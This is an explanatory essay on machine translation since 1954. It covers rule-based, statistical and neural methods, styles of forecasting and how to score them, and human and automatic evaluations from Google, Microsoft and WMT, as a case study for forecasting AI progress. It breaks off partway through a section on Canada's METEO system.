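# Machine translation forecasts since 1954 as a test of forecasting AI from computing power

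## Machine translation and the ways people have forecast it

Machine translation (MT) is the use of computers to translate text or speech from one human language to another. Research on it began in the late 1940s, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. Today people use it mostly to read things in languages they do not know, and professional translators use it to produce drafts that they correct.

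Since 1954 people have also been predicting when MT would become good, and many of the predicted dates have passed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the main weakness of expert surveys about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as broadly capable as a person) is that experts have no track record in predicting it, but they do have one for translation. Comparing the translation forecasts with what happened may show which forecasting methods deserve trust, and whether estimates based on computing power do better than the rest.

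### How the three methods work

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the sentence *The green witch arrived* and its Spanish translation, *Llegó la bruja verde*. This example is short enough to follow through all three methods that have dominated the field.

Rule-based MT relies on dictionaries and grammar rules that people write by hand. O'Connor's (2020) university lecture slides, *Machine Translation*, show the simplest kind in four steps. To translate *The green witch arrived*, the program first splits *arrived* into *arrive* and a past-tense mark. It then swaps each word for its dictionary equivalent, which gives *la verde bruja llegar* plus the mark. A reordering rule moves the adjective after the noun, and a last step turns *llegar* and the mark into *llegó*. The result, *La bruja verde llegó*, is correct Spanish, though the verb stays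 in its English position. Other words and sentences are harder to translate this way. *Slap* needs a whole phrase in Spanish (*dar una bofetada a*), German has different words for a wall inside a building and a wall outside, and a rule that swaps neighbouring words cannot move a verb across a clause. More ambitious systems parsed the sentence and rearranged its grammatical tree, which required more rules that people had to write and maintain.

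Statistical MT replaces the rules with probabilities counted from parallel text, which is text paired with its human translation. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, described such a system at IBM. They translated from French into English, but the procedure carries over to the witch. The program searches for the Spanish sentence *s* that makes this product as large as possible:

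P(*s*) × P(*The green witch arrived* | *s*)

The first factor, the language model, is the probability of *s* as a piece of Spanish, and estimating it requires only Spanish text. The second, the translation model, is the probability that a translator given *s* would write the English sentence, and estimating it requires parallel text. *La verde bruja llegó* and *La bruja verde llegó* contain the same words, so the translation model gives them similar probabilities. The language model gives the second a higher probability because *bruja verde* is by far the more common order in Spanish.

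Brown and colleagues' program learned which French and English words match from 40,000 pairs of sentences in the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, without being given any of the matches. They assumed at first that each of 9,000 French words was equally likely to translate any of 9,000 English words, and an algorithm then repeatedly re-estimated the probabilities from the sentence pairs. The final estimates gave *the* a probability of 0.610 of being translated as *le* and 0.178 as *la*. *Hear* had a probability of 0.992 of being translated as *bravo*, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!" In a second experiment, with a vocabulary of only 1,000 English words, the system gave reasonable translations of 48% of 73 new sentences.

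Neural MT trains a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, to predict the translation directly. In the standard design that Jurafsky and Martin describe, an encoder turns the words of the source sentence, or pieces of words, into lists of numbers. A decoder then produces the translation piece by piece, such as *Llegó*, then *la*, then *bruja*, then *verde*, choosing each piece based on the whole source sentence and the pieces already chosen. Most systems keep five to ten partial translations going at once, in case a promising first word leads to a poor translation. Training adjusts the network's numbers to make the human translations in the parallel text more probable. The system puts the verb first because the verb comes first in similar examples, without using a dictionary or a reordering rule.

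Large language models, neural networks trained on enormous amounts of general text, also translate on request. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a pool of candidate translations for each passage. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the system keeps the one with the most votes. This improves the translations but takes extra compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a system.

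### A short timeline

The methods overlapped for decades. The entries up to the 1990s follow Hutchins (2014), in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*.

- 1949: Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation circulates a memorandum that proposes translation by computer, with ideas from code-breaking and information theory.
- 1954: IBM and Georgetown University give the first public demonstration, from Russian into English.
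- 1966: ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, reports no prospect of useful MT, and American research nearly stops.
- 1970–1976: The US Air Force and then the European Commission install Systran, a rule-based system. In Canada, Meteo starts translating weather reports.
- Around 1990: The IBM group publishes its statistical results.
- Late 1990s: Babelfish offers MT online to anyone with a web browser.
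- 2005–2006: Google shows that its statistical system improves when it simply gets more text, and launches it between Arabic and English, as Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, recount.
- Mid-2010s: Neural MT overtakes statistical MT within a few years.
- 2024: Large language models join the leading systems at WMT, the field's annual conference and competition.
- 2026: WMT meets in Budapest in October. The programme that Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists is full of language models and multi-step "agents" built on them, but it still has a rule-based entry, for a language pair that includes Northern Sámi.

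Weaver suggested statistical methods in 1949, but nobody made them work for forty years. Researchers had dropped the idea on theoretical grounds, but Brown and colleagues thought the true obstacles were weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. They noted that computers had become five orders of magnitude faster since 1950, which works out to a doubling about every two and a half years. If they were right, someone in 1949 who had already chosen the right method would still have had to forecast both the growth of computing and the supply of text.

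### Four milestones instead of "solved"

A forecast that machines will "solve" translation cannot be scored, because people mean such different things by the word. Hutchins (1995) wrote in *Machine Translation* that perfect translation is "an ideal to which no human translator can aspire". Brown and colleagues mention English translators of Proust who tried to make the first word of a seven-volume novel the same as the last, as it is in French. By that standard nobody will ever solve translation. In the 1960s, though, American and Soviet scientists accepted crude, uncorrected output because they wanted the information quickly, and for some of them the problem was already solved well enough. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) had "MT is Not Solved Yet" in its subtitle at a time when millions of people relied on machine translation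 every day. What counts as solved also depends on which languages are included, and Saphra and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that machine translation was still impossible for most of the world's roughly 7,000.

The ambiguity goes back to the beginning. In the earliest years, according to Hutchins (2001), in *Machine translation over fifty years*, some groups wanted systems that were useful at once, however crude, while others did basic research towards high quality. A date from one camp says little about the hopes of the other. Four milestones keep such aims apart:

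- Milestone 1, a usable gist: a reader who does not know the source language can tell what a text is about and whether it matters.
- Milestone 2, publishable output in a narrow domain, such as weather reports.
- Milestone 3, the level of an untrained bilingual (a fluent speaker of both languages who has never trained as a translator) on most text in major languages.
- Milestone 4, the level of a professional translator on whole documents of most kinds.

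The four milestones differ in both polish and breadth, so they do not form a single scale of difficulty. Milestone 2 requires more polish than milestone 1 but much less breadth than milestone 3, since a system can produce publishable weather reports and be useless on a newspaper. Milestone 4's requirement of whole documents also matters. Most MT translates each sentence on its own, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, and the usual automatic scores cannot measure whether a document is coherent. A system could match a professional sentence by sentence and still give the same machine part two different names on two pages of a manual.

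### Styles of forecasting

Forecasts of MT, and of AI generally, rest on a few kinds of reasoning.

- Expert judgement: someone who knows the field names a date or a probability without showing a calculation. Example: a professor in 1954 expects working MT in three to five years.
- Task decomposition: the forecaster lists the abilities that translation needs and judges when, or whether, machines will have each. Example: translating "John saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" requires knowing that canyons do not fly, machines lack such knowledge, and so good MT is far off.
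- Survey: many people answer the same question, and the organiser reports the middle answer. Example: AI researchers in 2023 gave a median estimate of a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047.
- Curve extrapolation: the forecaster extends a measured relation between quality and time, data or another input. Example: if every doubling of the training text adds one point to a quality score, ten more points will take about a thousand times as much text.
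- Compute-anchored forecast: the forecaster estimates how much compute a capability needs and when that much will be affordable. Example: if professional-level MT needs a thousand times the compute that a laboratory can afford now, and affordable compute doubles every year, it is about ten years away.

Each style of forecasting has its own weakness, and for task decomposition it is the list of abilities. The Grand Canyon sentence comes from a 1997 article by the computer scientist Kevin Knight, which O'Connor reproduces. Knight then showed that a word-for-word translation makes acceptable Spanish. The Spanish sentence is as ambiguous as the English one, and the reader works out the meaning. The ability on the list was therefore unnecessary, at least for that sentence and that pair of languages.

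Extrapolating a curve is reliable only if the relation continues to hold, which is uncertain. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, credits extrapolation with the correct forecast that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made in 1995 about the chess computer Deep Blue, which reached its major milestone in 1997. In MT, Saphra and colleagues report that gains in BLEU, an automatic score for the overlap of word sequences between a machine translation and human ones, have grown with the logarithm of the amount of training text in every era. But they also stress that neural MT abruptly ended a decade of growth in statistical systems. Extrapolating the results of the old method does not predict when the new one will arrive. A compute-anchored forecast also needs an estimate of how much compute will be enough, which no curve supplies.

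Unlike the other four ways of forecasting, a survey collects forecasts that people may have reached by any style of reasoning. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), itself a survey of machine-learning researchers, presents the method as a way to gather subjective beliefs where progress is hard to quantify. One respondent may have extended a curve, another may have counted missing abilities, and a third may be repeating a date from a well-known compute-anchored forecast. The median combines all their answers, so if it proves accurate, that is evidence for asking many people but little evidence about how any of them should think. The wording of the question can also shift the answers substantially.

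### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast fairly requires the forecaster's exact words, the milestone they most plausibly describe, the date or probability, and any conditions. If a forecast said "within ten years, if funding continues" and the funding stopped in the third year, the forecast is untested rather than failed.

For a forecast with a date, the error is the year in which machines reached the milestone minus the predicted year. A forecast of 1960 for something that happened in 1990 has an error of +30 years, and a positive error means that the forecaster was too optimistic. If the forecast gives a range, the error is measured from the end closer to the actual year. If machines have not yet reached the milestone, the number of years since the predicted year is only a minimum for the error. The error should be reported with the length of the forecast, because missing by five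 years is worse when forecasting three years ahead than when forecasting forty. A forecast of "never" has no error in years, but it becomes wrong once machines reach the milestone.

For forecasts with probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that did not as 0. Zero is perfect. Suppose two forecasters consider whether machines will reach each of the first three milestones by a certain year, and machines then reach only the first two. (The figures are invented.)

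| Milestone | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Squared gap | Bold forecaster | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | | | 0.07 | | 0.27 |

The bold forecaster was exactly right twice, but one confident mistake made their score worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% to everything.

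Few of the early forecasters gave probabilities, and assigning them afterwards is risky because the score would depend mostly on how the scorer interprets the wording. If an event that "may well happen" does not happen, reading the phrase as 60% gives a squared error of 0.36, and reading it as 90% gives 0.81. The error in years is a safer measure for old forecasts, with any hedge noted alongside it.

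### Limits of the test

Translation is unusual among skills because it has a large stock of examples that professionals produced and others paid for. The Canadian parliament is required by law to publish its proceedings in both English and French, and from these alone Brown and colleagues could extract about three million pairs of sentences. The United Nations and the European Parliament have since supplied millions more. A forecasting method that did well on translation might owe some of its success to this supply of examples.

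People also remember forecasts selectively. MultiLingual (2024), a magazine for the language industry, marked seventy years since the Georgetown demonstration with an article that recalls a prediction of MT systems "translating almost everything within five years". *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reprints a newspaper report with a narrower prediction. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown professor who headed the project with Cuthbert Hurd of IBM, said that in five years, perhaps three, success "may well be an accomplished fact" in "important functional areas of several languages". That is closer to milestone 2 than to translating almost everything. Also in 1954, Neil Macdonald, whom the anniversary article doesn't mention, compared the demonstration in a computing magazine to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk and warned that "a vast amount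 of work is still needed". A collection of famous forecasts would therefore make the experts of the 1950s look rasher than they were as a group, though by how much is hard to tell. The only real remedy is to search widely for forecasts. For human-level AI, the research project AI Impacts had found around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, far more than anyone quotes.

Anyone who sorts old forecasts by style and milestone already knows how things turned out. They may file a failure under a style they distrust, or pick the milestone that makes a favourite look good, and the forecasters seldom explained their reasoning well enough to prevent this. Dostert's date, for example, reads like plain expert judgement, but the *New York Herald Tribune* also reported his projection that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had used six rules for 250 words, so the projection assumes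 that a vocabulary 80 times as large needs only about 17 times as many rules. That looks more like extrapolation from a single data point. Hutchins adds that nobody knows whether the words were really Dostert's.

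## What controlled tests show about translation quality

To score a forecast of good MT, we need to know when MT became good. The best evidence for milestone 3 (the level of an untrained bilingual) and milestone 4 (the level of a professional) comes from tests in which judges rate human and machine translations of the same text. The results have depended a good deal on who the judges were, how much text they saw and how good the human translation was.

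### Automatic scores

Many claims of progress since the early 2000s rest on BLEU, the word-overlap score that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed in 2002. Suppose the human translation, called the reference, is *The green witch arrived late last night* and two systems produce these translations:

| Translation | Single words shared | Pairs | Triples | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
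| The green witch arrived late last month | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 81 |
| The green witch came late last night | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

BLEU is the fourth root of the product of the four fractions, usually multiplied by 100. For the first translation, the product is 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/7, and its fourth root is 0.81. BLEU also penalizes short output, because a system could otherwise get high fractions by translating only the words it was likely to get right. If the output has *c* words and the reference has a larger number *r*, the score is multiplied by e^(1 − *r*/*c*), which is 0.85 for a six-word output and a seven-word reference.

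The first translation gets the date wrong and scores 81. The second is correct and scores 0, because *came* interrupts every sequence of four words. Researchers avoid such zeros by pooling the counts over a whole test set, which also evens out much of the effect of chance differences in synonyms. BLEU was therefore a reasonable guide while systems made many real mistakes. Once a system translates about as well as the person who wrote the reference, most of the remaining mismatches are legitimate alternatives, and improving on the reference lowers the score.

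The human reference translation may itself be wrong. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found that raters had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference passages from the WMT competitions of 2022 to 2024, depending on the language pair. They then deliberately added errors to some references, for example by replacing the painter Vicente Siso's name with Pablo Picasso's. None of the automatic scores they tried reliably detected the swapped names, and the swaps reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems.

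Newer automatic scores come from neural networks trained on human ratings or from language models instructed to judge translations. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports results from WMT's 2026 comparison of such scores with human ratings. For differences between translations of the same passage, the correlation with human ratings is 0.57 for a variant of BLEU and about 0.74 for the best language-model judges. The BLEU variant ranks whole systems almost as well as those judges, with 0.89 against 0.92 on a measure of agreement.

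Developers also train on the newer scores, which makes them less reliable as a measure of quality. At WMT in 2025, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it first or joint first in only two of 16. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) suspect that the cause was training against scores of the same kind. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) used automatic scores to choose among the translations of seven models. Of the 3,277 documents chosen, about 145 were in the wrong language, many of them in fluent Russian instead of Kazakh or Belarusian. Automatic scores are therefore at best supporting evidence for dating the milestones.

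### Human ratings

In the simplest human test, a judge sees one sentence with its translation and gives it a score, say from 0 to 100. This is cheap, and crowd workers can do it, but it misses inconsistencies between sentences, such as a *she* that later becomes a *he*. Crowd workers also tend to misjudge quality, marking down human translations that diverge from the reference and favouring literal machine translations. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirmed this earlier finding on German–English text.

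Document-level tests show judges the surrounding text, or ask them which of two translations of a whole article is better. Other tests count errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark every faulty stretch of text, assign it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and label it minor or major. A formula turns the marks into a score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) usually adds 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a paragraph with one major and two minor errors scores 7. WMT now relies mostly on a cheaper method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). The judge marks minor and major errors without categorizing them, then scores the passage from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view.

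Even careful judges disagree widely about how good a translation is. The Hunyuan team had ten annotators with degrees in English score 651 translations between Chinese and English. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged almost 16 points out of 100. Averages over hundreds of passages vary much less, but a gap of one or two points between a human and a machine may still be noise.

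### Google in 2016, Microsoft in 2018

In 2016 Google replaced its statistical system with a neural one, beginning with Chinese to English. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, reported that the new system reduced translation errors by 60% on average. They used 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each of six language directions, from English into Spanish, French and Chinese and from each of those into English. People fluent in both languages compared translations by the old system, the new system and a human, and rated each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

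The percentages for individual languages show how much of the gap in average ratings between the old system and human translators the new system closed, not how many fewer errors it made, since errors weren't counted. From Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and the human translators 4.64, so the new system closed 60% of the gap. From English to Spanish it closed 87%, scoring 5.43 against the humans' 5.50. Those are impressive figures for one change of method, but they apply to isolated sentences that the paper calls simple. A separate English–French test gave an early sign of BLEU's limits. An extra round of training raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, while the human rating fell slightly, from 4.46 to 4.44.

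In March 2018, a Microsoft team claimed human parity in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018). The team defined parity as the lack of a statistically significant difference between judges' scores for human and machine translations of a test set. Bilingual crowd workers scored translations of the 2,001 news sentences in WMT's 2017 test from 0 to 100, seeing one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time. By the team's own definition, the claim was correct. The best version of the system averaged about 69, as did a new translation that Microsoft had commissioned from professionals, while the reference translation that came with the test averaged about 62.

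Two groups re-tested Microsoft's translations within months. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) replaced the crowd workers with professional translators and varied how much text they saw. The translators compared the machine's version with the commissioned human one and chose the better, judging either faithfulness to the Chinese or the quality of the English.

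| What the translators compared | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Faithfulness, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| English, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| English, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The human's lead is statistically significant in every row but the first, where the machine has a lead that is not significant. Context changed the result for faithfulness because some errors can't be seen in a single sentence. For example, the system could translate the name of the same phone service several ways within one article, each reasonable in its own sentence.

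*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that half of the "Chinese" source sentences came from English articles that had been translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing, so it is easier to translate back into English. When Toral and colleagues kept only the text by Chinese authors and showed the sentences in context, the human translation scored higher than the machine translation. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and distinguished more sharply between human and machine translations.

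The parity claim survived in only one condition of the experiment. When professional translators judged single sentences of Chinese news for meaning, they had no significant preference between the human and machine translations. That is still remarkable for 2018, and it counts towards milestone 3. It does not count towards milestone 4, because the translators preferred the human versions of whole documents.

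### How the lead changed hands

Professional raters continued to prefer human translations for some years. Freitag and colleagues asked translators to re-rate the leading English-to-German and Chinese-to-English entries from WMT 2020, using the full documents and MQM, a method that scores translations by their errors. WMT's crowd workers had rated some machine translations as good as or better than human ones. The translators rated the human translations clearly higher, and from English to German the best machine translation had more than twice the error score of the two ordinary human references.

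Kim and colleagues' figures show that human translators' lead over machines has started to shrink. In WMT's MQM ratings of 2022 and 2023, the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. The exception was a Chinese–English reference that came twelfth of 16, which seems to reflect a poor human translation more than exceptional machine ones. In 2024 the reference ranked first in none of the three pairs. It came second for Japanese to Chinese and eighth for English to Spanish, and the two references for English to German came sixth and ninth.

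The 2025 competition is the broadest test so far, with 16 language pairs and texts from news, social media, speech and fiction in most of them. Kocmi and colleagues selected news, social and speech texts that an automatic tool predicted would be hard for machines, and then had judges rate the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. Human references were available for 15 pairs. These are the scores for the 13 of them that WMT rated with ESA:

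| Language pair | Best machine | Human reference | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 | +12.9 |
| Czech–German | 90.7 | 82.8 | +7.9 |
| English–Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 | +6.3 |
| English–Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 | +5.5 |
| English–Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 | +4.2 |
| English–Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 | +3.0 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 92.9 | 90.1 | +2.8 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 | +2.3 |
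| English–Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 | +0.2 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 | −1.5 |
| English–Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 | −3.4 |
| English–Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 | −4.3 |
| English–Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 | −9.9 |

In the two language pairs with MQM ratings, the human reference ranked first from Japanese to Chinese and tied with two systems from English to Korean. Overall, the human reference was in the top group in six of 15 pairs. Google's general-purpose language model Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine or tied for best in 14 of 16 pairs, and it matched or beat the human reference in ten.

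The table somewhat overstates the machines' advantage because it compares the best of about 18 systems with a single human translation. The human translations also varied in quality. Different sponsors paid different agencies, and Kocmi and colleagues note that such references may not be checked as thoroughly as a sworn translation or a published book.

The judges matter here too, as they did in 2018. WMT used professional translators for four of the 15 pairs and a team of translators and linguists for two more, and the human reference was in the top group for five of these six. University annotators and students or vetted crowd workers judged the other nine pairs, and the human reference was in the top group for one. The two sets of pairs also differed in languages and agencies, so the judges may not fully explain the difference in results. Experts don't seem to always favor human translators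 either, since the MQM ratings of 2024 went against the human references.

Kocmi and colleagues had one result checked by an MT researcher with translation experience, who found that judges of the English–Serbian translations had overlooked words that do not exist in Serbian and had marked correct passages as errors. The researcher then re-rated 40 documents and also marked passages that read exceptionally naturally. Gemini still did clearly better than the human translator on errors. Slightly more of the human's translation read exceptionally naturally, about 4.2% of words compared with roughly 3.5% of Gemini's.

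WMT (2026) changed the test again for 2026, planning to have judges compare systems directly. Some texts came with instructions like those clients give translators, such as to use a formal tone, follow a glossary or leave a web page's code intact. Kanojia and colleagues, who entered a system themselves, reanalysed the ratings for 16 language pairs. Human translation from scratch had the highest average rating of the 44 entries. Human post-editing, in which a person corrects machine output, ranked eighth when passages were weighted equally and second when documents were weighted equally.

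This does not mean that machines had fallen back since 2025, because human translations of either kind were available in only six of the 16 pairs, and the human reference had already won three of those (English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese) the year before. The human lead may also be small. Kanojia and colleagues' entry was 5.7 points behind human translation from scratch on the passages that both had translated, and on average 5.9 points behind six of the strongest machine systems. The two figures come from different passages, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best machines were about level with the human translators.

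An automatic judge ranked the two kinds of human entry in the opposite order to the human raters. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), post-edited translations have the best average rank of all entries, 1.3, and translations from scratch are in the middle of the table at 13.3. One explanation the paper considers is that a language model acting as judge penalises the freer choices of people who translate from scratch. The human ratings fit that explanation, which is another reason to doubt claims of superhuman translation that rest on automatic judges.

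### Where machines are still weak

Speech was the hardest kind of text in both years. In 2025 the best system from English to Estonian scored 97 on fiction and 71 on speech. The systems worked mostly from automatic transcripts, and transcription errors easily carry over into the translation. In Kanojia and colleagues' 2026 figures, human translation from scratch scored almost the same on speech (83) as on everything else (84). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 on plain text but 75 on documents that came with video or screenshots.

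Literary text scored higher than any other kind in 2025, with the best system above 94 in eight of the 12 language pairs out of English. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because the English source was two chapters of one amateur story, which WMT had not selected for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that judges who look for errors may give high marks to a dull translation that has none. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) tested this. Students who marked errors with MQM preferred professional literary translations to those of the best language models in only about 42% of cases, compared with about 82% when students picked the best and worst versions. Counting errors in the standard way can therefore miss most of what a good literary translator contributes.

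Long documents remain mostly untested. The two chapters have about 5,000 words each, which is long for MT research but much shorter than a book. Judges scored them in passages of around 100 words, and WMT cut the texts for its MQM language pairs into pieces of at most 12 sentences, so judges would probably miss an inconsistency between the first page and the last. Many systems also had trouble translating a whole text at once. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material as whole documents with the paragraph breaks intact, but Claude 4 managed only 68% and a small Llama model 27%, and the organisers had to give them the rest in pieces.

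Machine translation is also weaker on specialised text. The organisers of a WMT terminology task (2025) described general translation between well-resourced languages as nearly human, but called translation "far from being solved" in science, finance and law, where terms must be correct and consistent. Everyday material is harder to translate than the tests suggest. The Hunyuan team checked 5,000 translations of real-world material by their previous, fairly small model and found an accuracy problem in 56%. Their new version cut the share with mistranslations by 43%, which would still leave about a third. These counts come from automatic judges, so they may be too high or too low.

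Translation quality is hardest to assess in languages with little data, because both the systems and the tests are weak. The best machine translation into Maasai at WMT in 2025 scored 9.8 out of 100, and systems often produced Swahili instead. But the human translation scored 9.6, and the correlation between judges was only 0.17. Either the human translation or the ratings were very poor, so the near-tie doesn't show that machines match human translators. In Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal with far less text online than Hindi, the human translation and the best machine translations all scored above 90, so machines can evidently do well in some languages with relatively little data.

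Automatic judges give more favourable results for 2026. In *Hy-MT3*, the best models score in the mid-90s out of 100 both on 64 lower-resource languages paired with Chinese or English and on 33 more widely used ones. But the test sentences have been public since 2022, so they may have leaked into training data, and one of the two judges is the DeepSeek model that gets the top score. For translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh or Cantonese, the best system gets 92 by this method, but no system gets more than 72 by a second automatic method in the paper. Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer, in the proceedings of the European Association for Machine Translation (2026), tested 15 language models on 22 language pairs and got consistently lower automatic scores for pairs not centred on English.

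### Learning a language from one grammar book

Some languages have practically no parallel text. Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in the Indonesian part of New Guinea, has hardly any presence online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred sentence pairs, and asked them to translate. A person learned the language from the same materials for comparison. On chrF, a score like BLEU that compares sequences of characters, the best model got 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, compared with the person's 51.6 and 57.0.

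The models of 2023 could take in only part of the book at a time. In early 2024 Google gave all of it to Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner, but still did worse than the learner when translating from Kalamang. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) found that almost all of the benefit came from the book's example sentences and their translations. The explanations of grammar added little, so the models had still learned from parallel text, though from very little of it.

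AI researchers have predicted in surveys when machines will translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, given a single document in both languages. The Kalamang test is the closest trial of this, but it resembles the task only loosely, because the models had a grammar and a word list as well as examples, and were compared with one learner working alone. The results suggest that by 2024 machines were nearly as good as a diligent beginner, but they don't show that machines could match a team of linguists.

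### Dates for milestones 3 and 4

None of these tests included translations by untrained bilinguals, so the date for milestone 3 depends on the inference that a machine matching professionals on some kind of text should at least match untrained bilinguals on it.

Milestone 3 was reached between 2016 and 2024, depending on what "most text" means. If it means single sentences of edited prose, the date is 2016. Google's raters that year scored the neural system within 0.4 points of human translators on a six-point scale in all six translation directions, and within 0.1 in two of them. An untrained bilingual might well have done no better than the system. The date is 2024 if the text must also include whole documents, social media threads and transcribed speech. On a 2024 test that included such material, the best systems outscored professional reference translations in all three language pairs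 that WMT scored with MQM. Systems may have passed untrained bilinguals a few years earlier, but these tests cannot show when.

The early date for milestone 4 is 2025, and the late date is still to come. Machines reached the milestone in 2025 if a "professional" is the agency translator who wrote the WMT reference, if news, social posts, speech and amateur fiction count as "most kinds", and if the best system only has to win in a majority of the language pairs tested. They had not reached it by December 2026 if the standard is a translation that a second professional has revised, and if "most kinds" includes contracts, scientific papers and full-length published novels.

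## What the use of machine translation shows

For milestone 1 (a usable gist) and milestone 2 (publishable output in a narrow domain), records of use are better evidence than controlled tests of translation quality. They show whether anyone found the translations good enough, and some of the readers could have had a human translation instead.

### Russian science for American readers

In February 1964 the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio put a Russian–English system into full operation. It translated about 103,000 words per working day that summer, according to the National Academies' *Machine Translation at the Foreign Technology Division, U.S. Air Force Systems Command*, an appendix to the ALPAC report. The staff of 43 included post-editors, and a translation took 109 days on average. ALPAC called the result poor and noted that human translators would have cost less than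 half as much. Since readers saw text that post-editors had corrected, this system is weak evidence for milestone 1.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is a better case. Léon Dostert gave it a copy of the Georgetown system in 1964, and scientists there ordered translations of Russian papers and paid the running costs. *Computerized Russian Translation at ORNL* (Jordan, Brown and Hutton, 1977) reports that the laboratory translated many thousands of pages and that readers who knew the subject needed no post-editing. It cites a 1973 survey of users at Oak Ridge and in Europe, in which 92.4% of 58 respondents rated the quality "good" or "acceptable" and 87% preferred a machine translation to a human one that took three times as long.

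Those figures probably make the system look better than it was. Brown had designed part of the system, and a survey of users can easily miss people who tried it once and gave up. Gerrard (1976), who ran the laboratory's translation office, wrote that its earlier work had usually been post-edited and that she saw no prospect of doing without human editing soon. ALPAC was harsher. In the National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, it defined MT as translation without human editing and concluded that nobody had yet achieved it for general scientific text.

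The Air Force later switched to Systran, in 1969 according to its developer, Toma (1976). By the mid-1970s the division offered its analysts a choice of unedited, partly edited and fully edited output. An Air Force working group counted the pages for a period ending in March 1976, in a report now among the released files of the CIA (1976):

| Kind of translation | Pages | Share | Labour and materials per 1,000 words |
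|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, unedited | 20,991 | 51% | $8.63 |
| Machine, partly edited | 14,143 | 34% | $17.87 |
| Machine, fully edited | 951 | 2% | $32.38 |
| Human | 5,013 | 12% | $27.28 (draft) or $36.00 (finished) |

Half of what the analysts received was raw machine output, although they could have had better translations. Ten years later, *Machine Translation in the USAF* (Bostad, 1986) described a service that translated 50,000 to 60,000 Russian pages a year for several hundred researchers. Partial editing had become standard. A program flagged likely problems, such as unknown words and acronyms, and an editor corrected only the text around the flags, about 20% of the whole. Researchers sent back about 1% of the translations for heavier editing. However, they were experts who could use their knowledge of the field to work out what a clumsy sentence had to mean.

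### Weather bulletins in Canada

METEO, which translated Canadian weather forecasts from English into French, went into regular use on 25 May 1977. A research group at the University of Montreal had delivered a first version the year before. A translator had suggested the idea because the bulletins were repetitive and used a small vocabulary.

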